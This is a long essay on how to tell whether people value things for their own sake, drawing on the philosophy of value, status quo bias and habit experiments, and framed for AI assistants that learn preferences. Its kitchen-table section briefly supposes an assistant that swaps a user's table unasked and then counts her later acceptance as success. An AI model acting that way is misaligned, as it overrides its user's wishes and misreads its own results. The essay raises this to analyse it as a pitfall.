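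This treats replaceability as the sign that we do not value something for its own sake, which is the idea behind the substitution test. It is a good rule of thumb, with exceptions on both sides. Tenen's Candace would accept no replacement for her partner's family ring, although she cares about it only as a means. Matthes, in *Engaging with the Past*, questions the common assumption that whatever we value for its history is irreplaceable. One of Matthes's examples is the tea ceremony, which we value for its history even though people perform it afresh each time.

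Even if Tucker's argument worked, it would not show that all final value is intrinsic. Tucker concedes in a footnote that it is unclear how to apply the argument to O'Neill's untouched forest. The forest's value seems to depend on the absence of people, and there is no other valuable thing it could derive from. Tucker is confident of finding another way to handle such cases but does not offer one.

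Tucker thinks the pen, the dress and the coat have sentimental value, which is roughly the capacity to stir someone's feelings. It belongs mainly to particular things, such as an old trophy or a letter from a friend, and a thing can have it for one person and not for another. Lincoln's pen looks like an exception only because so many people have strong feelings about Lincoln. Sentimental value is not instrumental, since a thing can have it without bringing about anything else worth having. Tucker says it isn't final value either, because final value is impartial. Tucker thinks the other philosophers were wrong to treat "valued" and "valuable" as synonyms, because one person can love what another hates, but the same thing cannot be both good and bad as an end.

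This last objection doesn't affect an inquiry into what people value, since one person can treasure a trophy that another would like to throw out. The aim is to find what matters to a particular person as more than a means, and sentimental value as Tucker describes it fits that description well. Tucker's other point against the standard examples is a bigger problem for testing with substitutes. Something that is not a means may be a sign rather than an end. A person who refuses a copy cares about more than the thing's function, but the refusal doesn't show whether they care about the object itself, what it stands for or the person behind it.

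### A ring and its copy

In Langton's example, Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. Suppose a jeweller makes a perfect copy, including the scratches, and offers it to him with £200 in exchange for the ring, and Rudolph refuses. If he only wanted a band that fits, looks right and shows strangers that he is married, he should have accepted.

A man might refuse a substitute for his wedding ring for several reasons. He may care about this particular ring for its own sake, because his wife Clara put it on his finger at their wedding. He may want to wear a token of the marriage, and would be happy with any ring that had the right connection to it. Or he may not care about rings at all, and refuse because accepting would hurt Clara.

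Two further offers can distinguish these explanations. In one, Rudolph and Clara repeat their vows and she gives him a new ring, and the jeweller offers £200 for the old one. Clara would be equally pleased if he kept the old one. In the other, the jeweller again offers the copy and £200, but Clara has sincerely said that she doesn't mind which ring he wears and would enjoy spending the money on a weekend away.

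| What Rudolph cares about | Copy and £200 | New ring from Clara and £200 | Copy and £200, and Clara doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what a ring does | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| This particular ring | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A token of the marriage | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Clara's feelings | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |

If Clara put the copy on Rudolph's finger with a kiss, the copy would become a token of the marriage, and the last offer would then be the same as the one before it.

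People may also care about several of these things at once, and then the size of the payment can make the results misleading. Suppose this particular ring is worth £150 to Rudolph and having some token of the marriage is worth another £100. If he took the copy, he would lose both, worth £250 to him, so he refuses £200 both times. If he took the new ring from Clara, he would lose only the £150, so he accepts. His answers match those of someone who wants only a token, although the ring itself matters more to him. A tester would find this out by offering the new ring again with only £120, which he would refuse.

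Three refusals, as in the second row, would suggest that Rudolph cares about the ring itself, but he might simply be used to it. Suppose he learns that the jeweller mixed up the rings while cleaning them five years ago, so he has been wearing the copy ever since and the ring from the wedding is in the jeweller's safe. This reverses the status quo, as Kolber did with the experience machine. If Rudolph asks for the ring in the safe, habit is not the reason. If he keeps the copy, the result is harder to interpret, because the copy now has five years of history in the marriage too.

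Rudolph might also want the ring only for the feeling of closeness it gives him. To check this, suppose he has to part with it, and Clara doesn't mind what becomes of it. A jeweller offers him £200 if the jeweller can melt it down, or £180 if it must go intact to a collector abroad, where Rudolph will never see it or hear of it again. Either way, Rudolph loses the ring and whatever it made him feel. If he takes the £180, he gives up £20 so that the ring survives.

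## The view that favouring what already exists can be reasonable

Rudolph's ring has a past that no copy can share, but people also turn down replacements for things with an unremarkable past, because the thing is good and they already have it. G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, thought this could be reasonable. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could take its place. Cohen meant by "conservatism" only the wish to conserve things, and remained firmly opposed to the Conservative Party. Michael Otsuka recounts in the *Editor’s Preface* to a collection of Cohen's writings that the essay grew out of a proposal that Cohen's college, All Souls, accept outside money.

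This is a claim about what people have reason to do, not what they value. But many people may have the attitude Cohen describes, whether or not he is right to endorse it, and this attitude leads to the same refusals as status quo bias.

### Two grounds for keeping a thing

Cohen's first reason for favouring what already exists is that people can value a particular thing as the valuable thing it is, and not only for the value in it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's David. They imagine that Michelangelo could destroy the statue and use a unique material in it to carve an even more beautiful Eve. On Cohen's view, he should keep the David. Someone who would happily make the exchange treats the David as a container for beauty, to be discarded when a better one is available.

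The second ground is a thing's special relation to the person who values it. A bride may keep her wedding dress even though she could buy a finer one and nobody else would want hers. The two grounds differ in who would refuse a substitute. Only the bride, and perhaps her family, would mind losing the dress, but a stranger who has never been to Florence might mind losing the David.

Pugh and colleagues suspect that the second ground is usually the stronger. In another version of their story, there is enough material for both statues, but Michelangelo, having just finished the Eve, thinks of a still better sculpture that he could make only by destroying it. The case for letting him do so seems much stronger than in the first version. The Eve already exists, as the David does, but it lacks the David's long history of admirers. If most people share this reaction, much of our apparent loyalty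 to existing things is loyalty to things with a history, like Lincoln's pen.

Cohen's third idea, which gets less space in the essay, is that people should accept some things as given. Pugh and colleagues quote the example of a man who keeps replacing defective bits of his flesh, including some of his brain, with perfect artificial ones. Each new part is a functional substitute for the old one, and Cohen finds the scene "ghastly".

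### Replacement and change

Cohen's bias has limits, which Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection, expresses as a formula. Let x and y be the values of an existing thing and its possible replacement, leaving aside which of them exists, and let Δ(x) be the extra weight that the existing thing gets. One should replace it only if

y − x > Δ(x).

If a piano is worth 10 and gets an extra 3 for being the existing one, its owner should keep it when the alternative is worth 12, but replace it when the alternative is worth 14. Cohen did not say how large the extra weight should be. Crooked Timber's *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007) quotes him as saying that philosophers care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about the proportions. According to Pugh and colleagues, however, Cohen did think that justice always overrides the bias.

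Cohen objects to replacement much more than to change. He wanted All Souls to keep its identity, but not to stay exactly as it is. Pugh and colleagues point out that the college is still recognisably All Souls after acquiring plumbing, electricity and computers, but might not be if the fellows turned the chapel into a gym. They admit that it is hard to say exactly which changes respect a thing's identity. But the difference between improving and replacing is familiar from marriage, where a wife may hope that her husband becomes less envious without wanting to exchange him for a less envious man.

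A tester can compare how someone responds to offers to replace a thing and to improve it. Suppose the piano's owner refuses to exchange it for one worth 12, but gladly lets a restorer raise its value to 12. A general dislike of change should make the owner reluctant to accept either offer, so an owner who refuses only the exchange is probably attached to that particular piano.

### A bias that need not be a mistake

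This kind of loyalty depends on what already exists. If the other piano had been in the house all along, the owner might have been just as unwilling to part with it. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that such loyalty is a form of status quo bias but can still be fully rational.

Nebel defines status quo bias as preferring a state of affairs because it is the status quo, where "because" refers to a person's motive, which need not be their only one. Good evidence of the bias is that the person would lose the preference on learning that the state was not the status quo. The definition does not assume that the preference is a mistake. Many economists think it is, so Nebel looks for a theory of rationality that would support them.

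Economists often assume a subjective theory, on which all of a person's reasons come from their own preferences. Its holders cannot call a preference irrational because its object is not worth wanting, but they can require preferences to be well informed and not arbitrary. Nebel argues that neither requirement rules out status quo bias.

Better information might help someone who stays in a badly paid job only because they don't know the alternatives. But researchers have also found status quo bias in people who seemed to know the alternatives just as well. A subjectivist could require people to choose as if they did not know which option was the status quo. This would remove the bias, but it assumes that the status quo is irrelevant, which is the question at issue.

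The objection that favouring what already exists is arbitrary is more tempting. Derek Parfit imagined someone who dislikes pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on any other day. This preference seems arbitrary, perhaps because being on a Tuesday is such an artificial property. Existing now is not artificial in the same way. It is no stranger a property than being mine, and few people think it irrational to prefer an outcome because it is better for oneself.

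Nebel also imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, and to give every driver vivid memories of always having driven there. Many people would see no reason to refuse just because the British drive on the left. In Nebel's view, refusing would seem arbitrary because nothing about driving on the left is worth preserving for its own sake. A subjectivist cannot give this explanation, since it depends on what is worth preserving rather than on what anyone prefers.

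### Passing the reversal test

Nebel's positive case relies on Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even if we could replace them with things as good or better. One of Nebel's examples is the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Job still has reason to regret losing the first children. Nebel doesn't give a new argument for Cohen's principle, and claims only that if it is true, status quo bias is sometimes rational.

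To pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, people who would reject a change in either direction must explain why the present level is best. They can use Cohen's principle to do this. For example, suppose a village festival has always lasted five days. Ignoring tradition, a four-day festival would be worth 9, a five-day one 10 and a six-day one 11. The villagers add 3 to whichever length they already have, because changing it would end a tradition they value. The five-day festival scores 13 and beats both alternatives. If the festival had always lasted six days, the six-day version would have scored 14 and the five-day version only 10.

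The villagers' preference depends on the status quo, but they can explain it. They reject a change in either direction because it would end a valuable tradition, not simply because five days is the status quo. Their reason to preserve the tradition exists only while the tradition does. Nebel calls this a partial rescue because a large enough improvement would still outweigh that reason.

Cohen's principle also cannot justify every preference for the status quo. In 1985 many Americans objected when the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done better in blind taste tests. Nebel doubts that the old drink was valuable for its own sake, though some people might see it as part of their culture. People also tend to prefer whichever colour of car an experimenter has arbitrarily labelled the status quo, and most of them surely do not cherish that colour. So loyalty to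 valuable things explains at most some of the bias experiments have found. Nebel adds that people may use the principle to rationalise keeping things as they are, which is especially dangerous when the status quo is unjust.

### Preferences that follow the status quo

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe people who prefer x to y when they have x, and y to x when they have y, as having different preferences at different starting points. Although this pattern looks inconsistent, nobody has to hold contradictory preferences at the same time, because nobody starts from both points at once.

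But preferences that adapt to circumstances can be a form of sour grapes. The philosopher Dale Dorsey describes Erin, who spent years trying to become a dancer, failed, and then changed her preferences in order to be happy as a painter. Dorsey denies that this makes a great painter's life better for her than a great dancer's, because what is better for someone should not depend on which outcome is more likely. Nebel replies that this rule would exclude good reasons. For instance, whether the United States would be better off with metric units depends partly on the fact that it uses other units now. The rule would also require people to compare possible lives without regard to their actual projects and attachments. If Erin learned that she could succeed as a dancer after all, her sense of herself as a painter would give her some reason to keep painting, though perhaps only a weak one.

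Nebel agrees with Dorsey that a wife who has come to prefer being dominated by her husband is not better off for getting what she prefers. Nebel thinks her preference is irrational because of what domination is like, not because she adapted to it. Nebel therefore relies on judgements about what is worth wanting to distinguish healthy adaptations from harmful ones, and a record of people's choices does not contain those judgements.

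Nebel also sketches a more speculative defence. Larry Temkin has argued that one outcome can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. If so, there may be no consistent ranking of all the options, and one way to decide would be to compare each option with the status quo.

### Difficulties with Cohen's version

Once a replacement exists, it should get extra weight too. Bader points out that the piano's owner should then regret the prospect of an exchange, but be glad of it, or at least not mind, once it has happened. What people start with also affects what they end up with. Suppose three pianos are worth 10, 12 and 14, and the one already in the house gets an extra 3. Someone who owns the first will exchange it for the third (14 against 13), but someone who owns the second will keep it (15 against 14). The two owners have the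 same attitudes, but a tester who did not know which piano each had started with might conclude that their tastes differed.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises further objections to Cohen's principle. We have no reason to make a sandcastle last for ever, or to keep a pleasant sensation when we could have a slightly better one. The principle also gives the wrong answer about restoring what people have lost. If All Souls became a Christian rock label with some value of its own, the principle would give us a reason to keep the label but no reason to bring back the college. Nebel proposes instead that we should preserve some things for their own sake because survival is good for them, as it is for people.

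Offering to return the original can help a tester distinguish loyalty from a preference for whatever is there. Suppose movers deliver the wrong piano, a better one, and a week later the owner can have the old one back. An owner who favours whatever is in the house will keep the new piano, while one who loves the old piano will ask for it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains such requests by psychological attachment, which continues after the thing is gone and fades gradually. The owner should therefore be less likely to want the old piano back after ten years than after a week. Quigley also thinks that people become attached to things of no great value, and that being somewhat ready to do so is justified because people who always want something better are rarely content.

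O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) makes the more basic objection that our judgements about Cohen's cases do not support his principle over ordinary theories of value, which give no special weight to what already exists. For example, someone who would spare the David might think that it has a kind of beauty the Eve would lack, or that smashing masterpieces is bad in itself. On either belief, sparing the David could be the better outcome even if its already existing counts for nothing extra.

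O'Brien's Mirrored Histories case is meant to do better. In Quigley's slightly simplified description, time has no beginning or end. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the other, it begins to exist at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for equally long in both histories, but only the first contains its destruction. The person choosing between them lives alongside the thing either way, so the choice does not affect how much they can enjoy it.

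O'Brien argues that, for anyone who shares Cohen's attitude, this case supports Cohen's principle over many rival theories. The case also suggests another explanation of apparently conservative judgements, which O'Brien thinks is worth considering. Quigley accepts that some people may prefer the history without the destruction, but doubts that such an abstract preference explains much of their everyday loyalty. Cohen thought that every sane person is conservative to some degree, but it seems a sane person could be indifferent between the two histories. Many people also care more about the future than the past, and that alone would favour the second history.

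### When the existing thing is one's own life

Nozick's offer would replace most of a person's life, which is not obviously the kind of thing Cohen had in mind. An argument by Robert Adams, which Pugh and colleagues discuss, fits the experience machine better. Adams thinks people with good lives have reason to prefer those lives to better ones that would have been "too thoroughly different" in their projects, friendships and attachments. Entering the machine for life would end all of a person's real friendships and projects, however well the machine imitated them.

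On this view, refusing the machine could be reasonable even if reality did not matter in itself. Favouring what already exists might also explain why half of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine when they could have been rich artists in Monaco, provided that their simulated lives contained something worth keeping. Quigley's account does not require those lives to contain anything worth keeping, because people can be attached to things that are not valuable. But loyalty to an existing life does not explain why most of Rowland's respondents chose reality for Boris, who had spent half his life in reality and half in the machine.

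Refusing the machine out of loyalty is still different from refusing it out of habit. Nebel argues that a person who cared only about pleasant sensations would have nothing to be loyal to, since a better sensation could always replace the present one. Loyal people want to keep their particular friends and projects, not just have similar experiences. Their refusal therefore shows that they have an end beyond pleasant sensations, though that end may not be contact with reality.

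### What an AI system would be correcting

Imagine an AI assistant that learns from the choices of a woman called Marta. She keeps her old kitchen table when she could have a better one, but would have kept the better one if she had owned it first. Let u be what a table is worth to her regardless of which one she owns, and let k be the extra weight she gives to the one she has. She keeps the old table if

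u(old) + k > u(new).

If the old table is worth 10, the new one 11 and k is 3, she keeps the old one. With enough offers, the assistant could estimate k from her choices, but it could not tell from them whether k was a bias or a value. Exchanging the tables would leave her better off by 1 if k is only a bias, but worse off by 2 if it reflects loyalty to the old table. A developer who decides whether to keep k or set it to zero to "remove the bias" is therefore also assuming an answer to whether k is a mistake.

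Marta's later choices may not settle the matter. If the assistant swapped the tables while she was away, she might soon refuse to swap them back, since she would then give the new table the extra weight. An assistant that judged its work by her later choices would count this as a success, even if she had been loyal to the old table and would have forbidden the swap.

The developer might appeal to what Marta would prefer if she were fully informed. But if Nebel is right, better information need not remove k, and calling k arbitrary requires a judgement about whether the table is worth keeping. The assistant could also ask Marta why she favours the table. If she says that her children learned to write at it, k is probably at least partly loyalty. If she says that she is just used to it and wants help getting over that, the assistant has good reason to discount k. Her answer is useful evidence,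 though people can mistake habit for principle.

If the assistant still cannot tell whether k was habit or loyalty, it should consider which mistake it could correct. If it keeps the old table and k was only habit, Marta misses a small gain and can still get the new table next year. But if it has the old table chopped up for firewood and k was loyalty, it cannot give that table back to her.

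## The view that human means and ends do not separate cleanly

The substitution test assumes that a person's wants divide into means and ends, as they do in Yudkowsky's model. An assistant that asks whether Marta keeps her kitchen table out of habit or loyalty likewise assumes that the question has an answer. But people's wants may not divide this way. *Terminal Value*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry, says that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values that are "clearly distinct" from their instrumental ones.

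Bayesian Investor's blog post *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023) argues that human means and ends do not separate cleanly, using sex as an example. Evolution favoured sex because it spreads genes, but people often treat it as an end. This alone proves little, since the people involved were never trying to spread their genes. The post also argues that whether sex counts as an end seems to depend on context, including a person's culture. This is a bigger problem for testing, because the same person might give different answers in different surroundings.

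People who doubt the division between means and ends may have any of three claims in mind. Means may turn into ends over time. Some activities may be both at once. Or people may have no preference until somebody asks for one, and form it while answering.

### Motives that outlive their purpose

The psychologist Gordon Allport made the classic case for the first claim. Many psychologists of the time, including Freud and William McDougall, traced all adult motives back to a few instincts. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), Allport replied that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and stays absorbed in the subject for life. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful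 work loses him money.

This means that each test result describes a person's values only at the time of the test, though means and ends can still be distinguished. The young sailor would have accepted a job on land at the same pay. Later, as a banker, he would not accept a bigger desk in place of a boat. Both answers are accurate when given. An assistant would be wrong to rely on the young man's answer forty years later, or to ask the banker why he first went to sea and treat the reply as his present reason for missing it. Allport thought psychologists should study motives in their present form for much the same reason.

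McDougall objected that if practised skills became motives, the most practised ones should be the strongest, yet people do not normally walk, talk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport answered that a skill supplies its own motive only while it is incomplete. A child learning to walk walks for the sake of walking, and a learner driver is eager to drive, but an experienced driver mostly wants to get somewhere. Art and science can hold someone's interest for life because nobody fully masters them. If Allport is right, ends can also turn back into means, as driving does once a person has mastered it.

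John Dewey argued that people also revise their ends when they find out what the means involve. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he retold Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners touch the pigs, lick their scorched fingers and like the taste so much that they keep building houses and burning them down with pigs inside. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if ends had value apart from the means of reaching them.

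A defender of the division can reply that the owners want houses as well as pork, and are destroying the more valuable of the two. Their liking for pork need not change. Dewey's case is stronger when people change the aim itself. Someone who sets out to be a concert pianist may discover what eight hours of daily practice is like and end up wanting to play chamber music with friends. Dewey called such an aim an "end-in-view", a plan that guides what a person does now and remains open to change. The offer of a substitute gives people new information about the available means, so on Dewey's account it may lead them to reconsider their aim.

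### Pressing a lever for spoiled food

Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a task when hungry often went on performing it when full. Other rats had learned to take a long, difficult path to a goal. When the experimenter opened a short, easy path, they kept using the long one for a time, even after they had learned the new route. This is in effect a substitution test, and the rats refused the substitute, but few people would conclude that they valued the long path for its own sake.

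The more common explanation today is habit, a response that a familiar situation triggers directly, whether or not the animal still wants the result. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised the standard test for habit, called outcome devaluation. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then repeatedly gave them pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill, until they ate fewer pellets. A comparison group got both pellets and injections, but at separate times, so they did not connect the two. Finally, both groups could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered pellets.

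Withholding the pellets matters because a rat that kept receiving them could learn that pressing now led to something nasty. Without them, a rat has a reason to press less only if it remembers that the lever produced pellets and no longer wants them. The rats that associated the pellets with illness did press less, so they had been pressing as a means to food. Longer training changed the result in experiments that Adams published in 1982. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less when the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

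Allport might have said that these rats had acquired a new motive. The test does not rule this out by itself, since a rat that loved pressing would also carry on. But a motive and a habit should lead to different behaviour when something gets in the way. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) borrow an example about a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it. When he realises his mistake, he goes to another door. If he had loved the old one, he might have complained or waited for it to reopen. The banker misses the sea even in an office where nothing reminds him of it, and would presumably go to some trouble to get back to it. Going to trouble, especially in unfamiliar ways, is better evidence of an end than carrying on in a familiar setting.

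### Looking for habits in people

The rat results have been surprisingly hard to repeat with people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to succeed in 2009. They had 31 people, some for one day and others for three, press keys to earn two kinds of snack. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Those with one day's training now pressed less for that snack, while those with three days' training kept pressing for it.

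de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failures to produce habits through longer training, including two attempts to repeat the snack experiment. In another of the five, 74 students at Cambridge learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had six practice trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. The students with more practice were no more likely than the others to go on protecting the disconnected wrist.

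Two later teams also found that extra training made no difference in the snack experiment, but most people in both groups had kept pressing for the snack they were sick of. The teams inferred that one day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack, since they did not have to eat it on the spot and could have been saving it for later.

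To check, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each worth money. After one or three days of training, they told 107 students that gold would now cost them money. Most students then pressed less for gold, and the length of training again made no difference. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the announcement, judging by how pleasant they said the gold was. In the two earlier teams' data, too, people kept pressing more when the devaluation had worked less well on them.

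Persistence can therefore mislead a tester in two ways. The person may be acting out of habit, or may still have a goal that the tester thinks is gone. The second mistake is easy to make with substitutes, because a tester who has supplied the stated benefit another way may assume that the person no longer needs the original for it.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to detect habits with a different test, in which responding prevents the reward instead of producing it. These results do not show that people lack habits. Other researchers have found habitual responses when they force people to answer very quickly, and the same people respond according to their goals when they have more time. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests that a measurable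 effect of repetition may take weeks or months of practice, and adds that even the rat result does not always replicate. A tester who wants to keep habit out of the answers should at least let people take their time.

### Activities that are their own reward

The second claim is that an activity can be both a means and an end. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose that an activity feels like an end to the extent that the person mentally fuses it with its goal. They name four causes of this fusion: the activity and the goal have often occurred together, the activity is linked to few other goals and the goal to few other activities, the two are similar, or the goal is reached soon after the activity.

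It would be odd to ask people why they are strolling in the park, since they would probably answer that they want a stroll. The same walk may be only a means for someone crossing the park to get to work. Fishbach and Woolley, in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, place most activities between these extremes. For example, an employee may happily finish a report at home and still want to be paid.

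The claim about timing has led to simple experiments. Woolley and Fishbach (2018), in *It's about time*, found that people enjoyed a task more when a bonus for it came sooner. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, repeated this with 87 students, who read extracts from a Chinese translation of the *Meditations* and answered questions on them. All the students received a basic payment. In addition, 29 expected a bonus of 5 yuan as soon as they finished, another 29 expected it three days later, and the remaining 29 expected no bonus. Before any bonus arrived, the students rated their interest in the reading on a scale from 1 to 7.

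| Bonus | Average interest in the reading |
|---|---|
| 5 yuan at once | 5.15 |
| 5 yuan after three days | 4.41 |
| None | 3.77 |

The students may have mistaken their pleasure about the money for interest in the book. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second version with 58 students, who came back after three days to read another extract. By then the early group had received their bonus three days before and expected nothing more, while the late group was about to be paid. The early group still reported more interest, by 5.18 to 4.41. With 29 people in each group, this difference is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and Liu and colleagues accept that the second version does not fully rule out this explanation.

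If the effect is real, it makes a person's acceptance of a substitute harder to interpret. Most of these students would surely have taken the 5 yuan without doing the reading, which would suggest that the reading was only a means. Yet they also found it interesting, partly because of the money. A fused activity may still lack final value, however, because it can feel like its own reward while its appeal depends entirely on an outcome. Fishbach and Woolley count a gambler's excitement at the slot machine as intrinsic motivation, although the gambler might walk away at once if the machine stopped paying out.

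Fusion also depends on how many other means to the goal a person has in mind. Kruglanski, Pierro and Sheveland (2011), in *How many roads lead to Rome?*, studied goals that several interchangeable means could serve. In some of their studies people listed the means themselves, and in others the experimenters varied the number. The more means people had, the less committed they were to each one and the more committed they were to the goal. In six further studies, Bélanger, Schori Eyal and colleagues (2015), in *The “more is less” effect in equifinal structures*, found that extra means made a given means seem less effective, especially when the alternatives differed greatly from one another. In the last study, people also had less intrinsic motivation to pursue the given means.

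This complicates the substitution test, because offering a substitute means presenting another means to the same end. Someone who runs every morning for her health, and has come to love it, may love it slightly less after a tester describes the benefits of swimming, cycling and a new pill. The test would then make running look more like a mere means than it was before the test. The effect may be slight for something a person has loved for years, but a tester should expect it to grow with repeated offers.

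### Preferences formed by the question

The third claim goes furthest, since it implies that there may be nothing for a test to discover. Its best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who asked people about pairs of bets like these:

- **The safer bet** gives an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- **The long shot** gives a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

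On average, the safer bet pays (11 × 12 − 1 × 24)/12 = 9 chips, and the long shot pays (2 × 79 − 10 × 5)/12 = 9 chips. Many people chose the safer bet over the long shot. But when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most of these people priced the long shot higher. In their first experiment, published in 1971, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979, using real money and stricter controls, but got the same reversals.

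Suppose Viktor chooses the safer bet but would sell it for 8 chips, and wants 13 for the long shot. He ranks the safer bet first when choosing but second when pricing, although neither bet has changed. The usual explanation is that a price is a sum of money, so Viktor starts from the largest sum in view, the 79 chips, and does not adjust far enough for the small chance of winning them. When he chooses between the bets, he focuses on the chances instead. On this account, he puts a ranking together by a method that depends on the question, rather than looking up one he already has. Slovic called this the construction of preference.

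A tester could ask Rudolph to choose between his wedding ring and a copy plus £200, or ask him to name the lowest payment he would accept to swap the ring for the copy. If he refuses the £200 but later names £150, his answers imply different values for the ring, and it is not obvious which the tester should believe.

Still, Viktor always wants more chips. He constructs a trade-off between the chance of winning and the size of the prize, and a person can be vague about trade-offs while having definite ends. People also have more experience to draw on when a choice involves familiar things. Rudolph has worn his ring for years, whereas hardly anyone has had to decide what they would give up to stay out of the experience machine. People may construct many of their answers about the machine on the spot, which may be one reason the answers vary so much from story to story.

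### Measuring dependence by degrees

A defender of the test can accept that the line is blurred and reply that an assistant does not need a sharp one. It needs to know how much someone's wish for a thing would weaken if a given outcome disappeared, and that can be measured. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues measured this for each student by subtracting the change in pressing for gold from the change in pressing for diamonds. A student whose presses per minute fall from 100 to 95 for diamonds and from 100 to 20 for gold scores −5 − (−80) = 75. A score near 0 means that the loss of value made no difference.

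Psychologists can also put a number on fusion. Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, had people press a key to light up a tile before it vanished, which affected their chance of a small cash prize. They measured the tie between means and end by mutual information, which is how much seeing the one reduces uncertainty about the other:

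I(M; E) = H(M) − H(M | E).

Here M is whether the player hits the tile, E is whether the prize follows, and H is uncertainty in bits. If players hit half the tiles and win after every hit but never after a miss, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they win after 90 per cent of hits and 10 per cent of misses, it falls to about 0.53, and if hitting makes no difference to winning, it is 0. In two experiments with 365 and 249 people, players felt more absorbed in games with more mutual information. Average winnings did not explain this. In a later experiment, people who only watched the game showed no such pattern.

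This measures how closely a means is tied to its end, not how much anyone would care about the means without the end. A player who is completely absorbed at 1 bit might stop playing as soon as the prizes stopped. To learn what a person values, a tester has to separate the activity from the outcome and see what each is worth to them. Suppose a day's fishing is worth £30 to Hana if she catches her supper, fishing in an empty lake is worth £5, and the same fish from a shop is worth £15.

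Hana loses £15 of value if she is given the fish in place of the day out, and £25 if the lake is emptied. These losses add up to more than the £30 she started with because £10 of the value exists only when she eats a fish she has caught herself, so she loses it in both cases. There is no single correct figure for how much of her fishing is a means. But an assistant that knew all three amounts could predict how much she would lose from each change without deciding whether to call her fishing a means or an end.

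This is a good answer to the claim that some activities are both means and ends. It also works for motives that change over time, if the assistant measures again periodically, since Hana may come to love the empty lake. It does not answer the claim that people construct their preferences. If Hana says £15 when asked for a price but makes choices that imply £25, measuring either figure more carefully will not show which reflects her preference. The assistant can ask in several ways and rely on whatever stays the same, which may be only that she would rather catch her supper than buy it.

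## What people do when a real substitute is on offer

Real substitutes are easier to judge than the experience machine, which survey respondents have never seen. People can handle a copy of a toy, bid for a mug or read a message from a chatbot, and in some experiments their choices have real consequences. But experimenters have not always managed to offer a substitute that works and that people believe in.

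### A machine for copying toys

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, the psychologists Hood and Bloom (2008) offered young children copies of their own toys. They showed the children a scientific-looking machine that appeared to copy any object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice slipped in the replicas from behind a screen (University of Bristol, *Why children love their security blankets*).

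Children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as a blanket or bear they took to bed every night, than for a favourite toy. A quarter refused to let a machine copy their attachment object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

The comparison with favourite toys makes the refusals more informative, because a child who found the machine alarming had the same reason to keep a toy truck out of it. But a child who thinks the machine might ruin things may risk the truck and not the bear, even if she would be perfectly happy with a copy of the bear. The children who allowed the copying and then asked for the original are better evidence, because by then the machine had done no visible harm.

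Habit could also explain the result, since the child has slept with that bear for years. Hood and Bloom's second experiment used objects the children had no history with. Children often valued a possession of Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but they did not prefer the original over the copy for another kind of valuable object. So they did not simply think that copies are worse. Some may have reasoned that adults would pay more for the Queen's real belongings, which would be an instrumental reason for preferring them.

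Children may also doubt that a "perfect" copy is perfect. Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom tried a similar trick with a live hamster in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* Children aged five and six thought the second hamster had more of the first one's physical properties than of its memories. When the first hamster had a name, they were even less inclined to think its memories had carried over. A child who half believes that her bear knows her might therefore expect a copy not to know her. If she wants the bear only for the company of someone who knows her, she would refuse the copy even though she doesn't value the bear for its own sake.

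### Originals, copies and a stall in New York

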